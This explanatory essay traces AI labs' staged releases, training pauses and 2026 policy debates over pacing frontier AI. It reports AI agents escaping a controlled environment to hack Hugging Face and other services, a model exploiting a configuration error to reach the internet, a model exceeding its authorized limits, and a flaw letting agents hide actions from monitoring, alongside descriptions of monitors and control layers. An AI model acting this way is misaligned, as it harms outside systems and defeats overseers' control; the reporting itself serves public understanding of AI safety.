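Roose remarked that it was odd for executives to call their technology a possible threat to humanity while racing rivals to build it. Fear of losing the lead explains why no company paused alone, but not why the companies' leaders didn't sign the March letter, which asked every key developer to pause together. They could fairly have objected that its limit was too vague and that six months was too short to agree on anything, but none of them organized a better version in 2023.

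Not all AI researchers agreed with the warnings. LeCun, who had signed in 2015, did not sign the extinction statement, and other skeptics thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a broader survey led in late 2023 by Katja Grace, who had earlier studied Szilard, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and respondents disagreed about whether progress should be faster or slower. Most people the team contacted did not reply, and those with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Still, the answers suggest why so many experts would sign an extinction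 statement but not support a pause. A researcher who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster may want much more safety research and still expect that continuing AI development will turn out well.

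## AI developers withhold models and pause training, 2019 to 2026

An AI company gives up very little by signing a statement about risk, but it may lose customers or its lead over rivals if it withholds a finished model or stops a training run. From 2019 onwards, several companies took such steps, although no law required them to. OpenAI's handling of its language model GPT-2 was the first case to set off a wide debate.

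### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could take the start of a text and continue it in coherent paragraphs. The company had trained four versions with different numbers of parameters, the adjustable values in a model, but at first it published only the smallest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explained that the larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, and that people might use them to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

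OpenAI called its approach staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, by size or by group of users, while researchers study misuse and risk. The company could watch how people used a small version before deciding whether to release a larger one. In May it also published sample text from all four versions so others could build programs to detect machine-written text. Four outside institutions got early access to the larger versions, some of them under a legal agreement that barred commercial use.

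One of the four, Cornell University, tested whether people believed what GPT-2 wrote. OpenAI's announcement of the final release gives the average credibility scores.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Going from 355 to 774 million parameters raised the score by 0.65 points, but doubling the size again raised it by only 0.19. The model OpenAI had released by August was therefore almost as convincing to readers as the largest version, which left little reason to withhold that version on those grounds.

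OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no working tools, and the people discussing it knew little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. OpenAI's warning had therefore drawn some attention to the danger, as American physicists' silence did when Georgy Flerov noticed it. Monitoring public forums could not reveal what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing, and OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

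Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version of GPT-2 before OpenAI released its largest one, partly to show how easy this was. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, also replicated the model and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, after withholding it for nine months. Solaiman and colleagues reported minimal evidence of misuse and concluded that secrecy would no longer work, because a motivated person could reproduce the full model using the method and smaller versions the company had already published. The lack of visible misuse does not show whether the delay helped, because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

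The episode influenced some other developers. Researchers at the University of Washington released their fake-news generator, Grover, in stages, and the company Hugging Face kept some of its language models private. But each group still decided for itself, and Salesforce published its comparable model in full.

### When publication helps attackers

OpenAI's critics borrowed many of their arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public soon afterwards. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, at first objected to OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published its model, he said that such models were dangerous and argued for openness on that basis, because researchers needed them to develop defenses.

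Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when this reasoning holds. They compared what attackers and defenders each gain from the publication of research, leaving aside its other benefits.

Publishing research helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and would not have acquired it otherwise. It therefore most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Publishing the code or the trained weights as well lets less skilled people use the result.

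Defenders gain from publication if it tells them something new and more people then work on a remedy. But an effective remedy also has to exist and reach everyone who needs it at a reasonable cost. Software usually meets these conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it over the internet.

Other fields do not meet these conditions. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system with one that had no master key. Research on how to make a new virus can be even harder to remedy, because scientists may be unable to develop a vaccine.

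Shevlane and Dafoe thought that openness probably does less for security in AI than in software. With GPT-2, for example, a detection program might catch some machine-written text, but developers can't send out an update to make readers harder to fool, as they can to fix a software flaw.

They also rejected the common excuse that publishing is acceptable because another group will soon publish the same thing. They advised researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. Frédéric Joliot's team used a similar excuse in 1939, and nobody kept silent. The advice is sound for drafting a common policy but less useful for predicting what one laboratory can achieve by withholding its work, since the Brown students published their copy even though OpenAI had withheld the original.

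### Withholding becomes a way of doing business

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an online service instead of publishing the weights. This let the company cut off users who abused the model and also charge for its use. In 2023 OpenAI left the model's size and training details out of its technical report on GPT-4, giving both competition and safety as reasons.

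Those two motives lead to the same behavior, so outsiders can't tell from private weights how much a company cares about safety. A delay that costs the company money is better evidence. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided in the summer of 2022 not to release its new chatbot, Claude, because he feared setting off a race to build more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and holding Claude back probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

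Many people who worried about AI took the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety before money. Amodei told TIME that it was "not totally clear-cut," since the race began anyway. The decision also did not commit Anthropic to staying behind its rivals. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable model available to the public.

### Leaked and open weights

A company that withholds weights also has to keep them from leaking. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the service opened (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023).

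Other developers publish comparable weights on purpose. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model in years to run more safety tests, because it could not recall the weights once they were released. On the same day, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several programming tests.

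The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models lag behind the best closed ones by about four months. This gives a rough idea of how much time withholding can buy:

- If open developers work independently, a comparable model will be available for anyone to download about four months after the closed one is ready, and further secrecy gains nothing. With a lag like this, a release schedule as long as GPT-2's would lose its purpose after four of its nine months.
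- If open developers depend on the closed model's answers to train their own, the four months begin only when the company starts selling access. Waiting another six weeks before doing so would extend the total to nearly five and a half months.

A four-month average may not hold for a specific ability, such as hacking. The estimate also does not cover rivals with closed models, who may catch up sooner.

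How much those months help depends on the available defense. Four months is long enough to patch many programs but too short to teach the public to distrust convincing text. So by Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, withholding a model good at finding software flaws can achieve more than withholding GPT-2 did.

### Restricted models and a changed pledge

In 2026 both leading American developers staged the release of models by user instead of by model size. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but allowed only a small group to use its full abilities in cyberattack and defense. Selected defenders could therefore search for security flaws with a strong model before attackers had anything comparable.

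A flaw that OpenAI disclosed in October shows both the value of such searches and an obstacle to them. While testing its own defenses, the company found that a bug in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, could let an attacker run code on other people's systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), programmers had fixed the bug in Brotli's source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Users remained exposed for months after the fix was written, which is longer than the lead that withholding a model is likely to provide.

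Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved one model altogether, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. This is the closest parallel to a scientist who withholds a finished result. OpenAI apparently continued the series, however, since a headline in HK01's *ChatGPT面世4周年 OpenAI拋出震撼底線* at the end of November refers to the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra.

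While Anthropic was restricting a model, it was also loosening its promises. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy pledged not to release models above certain levels of ability until stronger safeguards were ready, and other companies published similar policies. Anthropic also promised early on to define the fourth level of precautions before reaching the third. In May 2025 it released its first model under the third level, Claude Opus 4, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that it had not done everything it originally promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had since revised the 2023 text and that the current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level.

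In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the company's argument against pausing alone, but it makes a pause least likely when several companies are close together and under the most pressure to cut corners.

A company can revise a voluntary policy at any time, so the policy's text is a weak guide to what the company will do. Anthropic, for example, dropped the pledge but still delayed training within a year.

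### OpenAI's pauses, July to October

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosted many of the world's open models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes the company's response. Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. Engineers then checked each kind of work separately before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release.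 It kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until August 28 by its own account.

A second reason for the slowdown was the model Astra. On August 7 OpenAI had concluded that Astra might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security, but much of it stopped until engineers could move it to better-protected systems.

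OpenAI spent the time isolating its research systems from the internet and extending its monitoring. Detectors now inspected a model's internal activity as it wrote each piece of text and passed suspicious cases to automated investigators. Staff had 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert was false, and otherwise were expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models, a continuing expense that a company concerned only with appearances could have avoided.

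But OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products during the August pause. It also had reasons to pause that were unrelated to the long-term dangers of AI. Its software had just broken into other firms' systems, and the company would face lawsuits if that happened again.

A similar incident nearly occurred on about September 20, when a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time OpenAI paused training of its most capable models more broadly. It then had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet.

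OpenAI ended that pause on October 1, when it "resumed reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models," according to a company statement quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. (Inference means running a trained model.) OpenAI announced the resumption on October 23.

The discoveries by OpenAI's agents are good evidence that the company used the time for real security work. Outsiders have confirmed less about the repairs. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that evaluate the safety of AI systems, reported that their review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but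 The Straits Times reports that they had not verified this.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's models had been involved in similar but less severe incidents. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company reported that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

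On November 30 Anthropic announced a longer delay. It would postpone pre-training of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. This was the main one of several voluntary measures that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described as first steps towards a law he wanted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes his statement that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

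The company also held back full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It had continued to release models in the preceding months, including updates to its most advanced ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers and researchers to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. They had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems. Anthropic was also building restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make the weights harder to steal.

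Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. By his figures, the delay would cut that lead by 12 to 23 percent if Chinese companies continued at the same speed. Six weeks is also about a third of the four-month lag that Epoch reports for open models.

Investors did not appear to mind the delay. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Something other than the delay may have caused the rise, but it still makes the delay harder to treat as an obvious financial sacrifice. The public also cannot check whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to begin training in November.

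Amodei opposed a full stop, writing that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable." He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believed companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks Anthropic can do this or how it would discover that it could not. OpenAI has similarly promised to slow or stop work on systems it finds itself "unable to sufficiently safeguard." Both companies would decide for themselves whether to stop, even though stopping would hurt them.

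### The censors of 1940 and the companies of 2026

Gregory Breit's committee, which screened American papers on fission from 1940, solved several problems that the AI companies have not.

Nuclear physicists found it hard to refuse voluntary restraint because they needed journal editors to publish their work. An AI company can train a model on its own computers and sell access through its own website without an editor's approval, so restraint across the industry depends on every leading developer taking part.

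Breit's referees could also judge each paper by reading it. OpenAI consulted others about GPT-2 but decided for itself when each version was safe to release. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. If developers made that choice, outside testers might soften their criticism for fear of losing access. The board would have resembled Breit's committee, but it could not have acted on a model that its developer never submitted.

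A pause is even harder to verify because the evidence is inside the company. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access," and OpenAI made the same commitment. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. thezvi argues that neither company has given evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. The evaluators also work at the company's invitation, a weakness the 2021 proposal was meant to fix.

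Physicists who held back papers could also expect to keep the credit for them, but an AI company that delays a product cannot recover the sales it loses to a rival. Amodei believes that such a company gains in other ways. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi accepts that this may work but suspects that some candidates name safety practices to fit in.

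OpenAI pointed to the lack of reward for restraint on the same day as Anthropic's announcement. In an essay, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, claimed that OpenAI's September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that the company did not know whether others followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They asked for common standards so that a cautious company would not fall behind.

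A drawback of both systems is that research can continue in private. American work on fission continued under Breit's censorship, and an AI company can still use a model it withholds from the public to build the next one. As AI does more of the research, delaying a release slows the company less, unless the company also restricts internal use.

### Antitrust law

American law makes it risky for AI companies to agree on a pause. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts normally treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever its purpose. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in November to start training their next models no earlier than January, customers could have argued that the two had conspired to delay better products.

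A concern for safety is not a reliable defense in an antitrust case. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the engineers could not justify their rule by claiming that competition itself was harmful.

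Antitrust law allows other kinds of restraint. A company may delay its own model, as Anthropic did, and hope that others follow without any agreement. Competitors may often set technical standards together, so a shared method of testing models for dangerous abilities is much safer legally than a shared date for releasing them. But the more directly a standard limits the speed of development, the more it looks like a limit on output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could exempt an agreement from antitrust law, or require every company to wait, which would make an agreement unnecessary.

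This difficulty affects OpenAI's proposal more than Anthropic's. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on the limits and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei wants a law. The physicists of 1940 didn't face this difficulty because they competed for credit rather than customers, and no company was selling products based on chain reactions.

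### How to measure pace

Any limit on the speed of AI development, whether companies or the law set it, must be based on something measurable. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed in a given country or worldwide. Pacing in this sense requires a test for whether a model has reached that level.

OpenAI proposes to use perplexity, together with other evaluations. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes perplexity as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity over *N* tokens is the product of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually followed, raised to the power of −1/*N*. If a model gave three correct tokens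 probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

This measure is useful because it keeps falling as models improve, whereas a model can reach the top score on an ordinary test. But companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the result. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, so its perplexity on that word is 16. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4, even though it gives the whole word the same probability. Companies could correct for this by measuring per letter on an agreed text, but they would also have to show that nobody had trained on that text.

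Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare across companies. It also misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This gap is serious because perplexity mainly tracks pre-training, and the training OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning. Diario TI adds that the company's figures come from its internal code, which outsiders cannot check. It also notes that OpenAI's essay does not specify where the first limit should be or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

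METR tried to measure the speed of progress directly by examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI. According to WPXI, Anthropic had invited METR to do the study, so this method works only if a company cooperates or the law requires it to.

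Amodei's other measure is a waiting period, which requires only tracking the days and recording how the company uses its models. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and the company may lengthen its waiting period.

A waiting period has little effect while people and computers need months to build each model, but it would matter more if automated research made that work very fast. Even if building a successor took no time, a 14-day wait before each new model could help build the next one would limit a company to about 26 generations a year. A 60-day wait would limit it to six, and a 90-day wait to four. These limits assume that older models, which could keep working during the wait, could not build the successor themselves. Someone would also have to decide how different a model must be to count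 as new.

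## AI insiders appeal to Washington, 2026

A company that delays using a new model needs a government to make its rivals wait too. In 2026, people inside the AI companies took this problem to Washington. Employees signed a letter in July, a researcher resigned in September to warn the public, and leaders at Anthropic and Meta published warnings in the autumn. The Trump administration responded mainly with voluntary arrangements, while some members of Congress wanted to ban the most advanced AI.

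### The letter of July

In late July, about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement on automated AI research. Euronews' *The people building AI are asking governments to 'decelerate' the industry* (2026) presented it as a response to the hacking, but the statement does not mention the incident.

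The signers argued that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might therefore need the option to slow development to gain time. But every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet had a way to slow them all together. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

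The insiders went to a government instead of their own managers because a company willing to slow down would need a way to check that the others had slowed too, and an authority to deal with any that had not.

The signers named who should act, which made their request more specific than the one-sentence extinction statement of 2023. But they gave no budget, deadline or responsible agency, and they did not list the tools. An administration could meet the request with a small research grant, or do nothing without openly refusing. The signers also asked only for the ability to slow down, without specifying when anyone should use it.

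The letter's site listed 1,171 signers on July 29, and Financial Express counted 1,293 about a day later. Only 13 people had signed the 2024 letter asking for protection for employees who speak out.

The signers were also unusually senior. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic cofounders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, also signed, as did Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to run Safe Superintelligence. These signers supported a letter that would slow their own work, whereas few people at the leading laboratories had signed the 2023 pause letter.

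Signing did not commit the signers' employers to anything. According to the site, their comments were personal and did not necessarily represent any company's views. But a chief executive's signature is hard to separate from his company's position, and Anthropic had already argued in June that the world should have the option to slow down. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, wrote that many prominent AI leaders, including the head of DeepMind, had publicly supported being able to do so.

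The signers' comments show that they wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the feedback between AI and AI research to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wanted companies to slow down together. Sutskever thought the plan would work only internationally and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed to help create common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A public list of names can do this, as the 2023 extinction statement did, even if the government never replies.

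### What Washington was already doing

The letter's signers wrote that they were building on existing work to monitor the release of new models. On June 2 President Trump had signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It encouraged developers to give the government and some critical infrastructure operators access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had set 90 days. The shorter period suited developers, but this does not prove they asked for it.

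The order came eight weeks before the letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The new models' capabilities were a likelier cause. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that models capable of cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had thrown the administration's hands-off strategy into disarray. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public, and the existence of a model its maker would not release may have persuaded officials more than any statement about future risks.

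Federal agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to write a framework for testing models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in Washington that week and told CNBC that he had already seen the proposed framework. He said he would meet Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and he met two Republican senators. He therefore had excellent access to the government on a subject that directly affected his business.

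On September 9 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the White House AI framework, which was still confidential (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The groups objected to a secret process that gave the government early access to new models. AI companies had seen the document, but these critics had not. In the 1940s, classification gave government officials a similar advantage over their critics.

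### The feud with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Defense Department clashed over the limits Anthropic placed on the use of its models. Such a dispute tests whether a company can maintain its limits, because the government that wants fewer of them is also its customer and regulator, and employs some of its former staff.

The administration's feud with Anthropic may have affected the government's AI testing center, a small unit of the Commerce Department then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. In April it hired a former Anthropic researcher as its director, and within days the White House asked him to resign. According to Hindustan Times, some officials felt that the feud was the reason.

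This evidence about motive is secondhand and comes from people the article does not name. If they were right, the person penalized had already left the company, and the penalty could discourage other researchers from moving into government. Despite the feud, Anthropic signed an agreement with Trump that September, which would be hard to explain if the White House had decided to punish the company permanently.

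### Coxon resigns

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic after four months as a researcher. He wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. He gave up his equity in the company, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026).

Two current Anthropic employees confirmed Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believed. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment science there, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within the next few years. Their replies made Coxon's short time at the company less important, since his claim no longer rested on what he had seen himself.

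The replies are much weaker evidence about the danger itself. Neither man gave a probability in these statements, and "could" is compatible with 1 percent or 50 percent. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, which is more useful because it can be compared with other estimates. Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had also put it at 10 percent or more, so the beliefs that startled Congress in September 2026 had been published years earlier.

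Another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, had left about two weeks earlier. He said companies were racing to build machines much smarter than people while "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Benton planned to stay in the field and evaluate AI systems from outside the company.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for action within days. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bill he had written with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Moran asked for prudent lawmaking and wrote that "we need AI to flourish." Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a special committee on AI, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress.

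The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency. The House was due to meet on only four more days before the November elections, and its speaker, Mike Johnson, planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers. Some Democrats had doubts too. The senior Democrat on one committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker did support a special committee, because its members would do the work of learning about AI.

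Coxon therefore got Congress's attention quickly and without a meeting. But Congress had not yet made a decision, and many Democrats were already speaking of AI as a subject for 2027.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on September 12, four days after Coxon's post. He gave two reasons for changing his mind, neither of which was Coxon. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about that summer, mostly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei thought that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

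His warning is unusually specific because it describes a kind of event that other people could recognize and covers a period ending in September 2027. But he predicted only what such agents could do, so the prediction would not be refuted if no such event happened in that period.

Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He wrote that models were then too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have learned much from studying them. Researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong, he argued, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This addresses a weakness of the pause letter, which asked for six months without giving researchers much to study. But the same reasoning always favors delaying a pause, since next year's models will be more informative than this year's. A developer could use it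 to put off slowing down until the danger was close.

His plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators lasting access to their work, like the access banking supervisors sometimes have in banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, those governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, he also wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported.

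The third step may conflict with another of his proposals. Amodei wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to protect its models better against theft, so that China would not overtake it during a slowdown. Chip controls could make a slowdown safer for American companies by preserving their lead. But Chinese leaders might see an offer to pace AI as an attempt to make that lead permanent, which is how Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan in 1946.

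Other executives reacted quickly. Altman agreed with Amodei, promised the same access to evaluators, and said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. Elon Musk posted, "Dario is right." Altman's promise is good evidence that one insider changed another company's stated policy, although his remark shows that OpenAI had been discussing pacing before the essay appeared.

The July letter had some influence here too. Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from it and linked to its site. He had signed the letter, so it may have given him a name for what he already thought. Either way, its clearest effect by September was on the companies rather than the government it was addressed to.

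### Trump's answer and the accord

After the Hugging Face attack, Trump said he was weighing "controls" on AI but did not want to "restrict" developers, according to Financial Express. Two days after Amodei's essay, Axios reported that Trump had rejected guardrails and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On September 26, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes," according to CBS News.

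Three days later Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding." Business Standard's *US AI accord* described four layers of control:

- Each company monitors what its models can do during training and use, and makes sure that they do not break into computer systems.
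- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The clause about breaking into computer systems almost certainly reflects the summer's incidents, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had just done that. The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, and Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated measures similar to his. The layer is weaker than his proposal, because a company can choose its own auditor and the signers agreed on no common testing method. An auditor who checks the controls from time to time may also miss what an evaluator with an employee's access would see.

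The accord does not limit the speed of AI development. It commits the companies to meet regularly and set safety standards, the kind of cooperation that antitrust law usually permits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November, the administration had still not explained how it would check compliance, according to Gestión's *Seguridad de la IA en EE.UU. bajo la lupa*.

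The companies had not necessarily lobbied for a weak agreement. On September 9 OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, and Amodei wanted governments to require other developers to admit evaluators. Two of the six signers had thus publicly asked for binding rules, but Trump gave them a voluntary agreement. They may have lobbied for something milder in private, and the accord required little of them, so their public requests do not settle what they wanted.

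On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence used the word for machines that surpass people at nearly everything, but the order applied it to the whole field of AI. A law that prohibited "superintelligence" without carefully defining it could now be read to cover almost any AI.

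### The channel with China

The signers of the July letter had asked for an international effort. The nearest thing to one came on September 25, after a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," Axios reported. The Chinese government called it an AI dialogue.

Amodei applauded the channel and the plans for further cooperation. Reporting an accident to a rival is much easier than limiting one's own progress. It requires no inspection of laboratories, and both governments benefit if neither mistakes a runaway program for a deliberate attack. They could later use the channel to discuss the pace of AI development, but neither agreed to slow anything. The channel came out of a summit that also covered trade and tariffs, and no public evidence shows that the employees'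 letter put it on the agenda.

### The government's testing center

Any law on pacing AI development would need officials who can judge how capable a model is. The government's testing center was the obvious place to find them, but it lost staff and independence throughout 2026.

In May White House officials told the center to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Musk's AI company. In June Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out Trump's order. Hindustan Times reported that some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain control of testing. David Sacks, a White House adviser, had warned that too much testing by anyone could slow the release of new models.

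On October 12 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. The commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the center six months earlier, before the July letter. A White House official said the center needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

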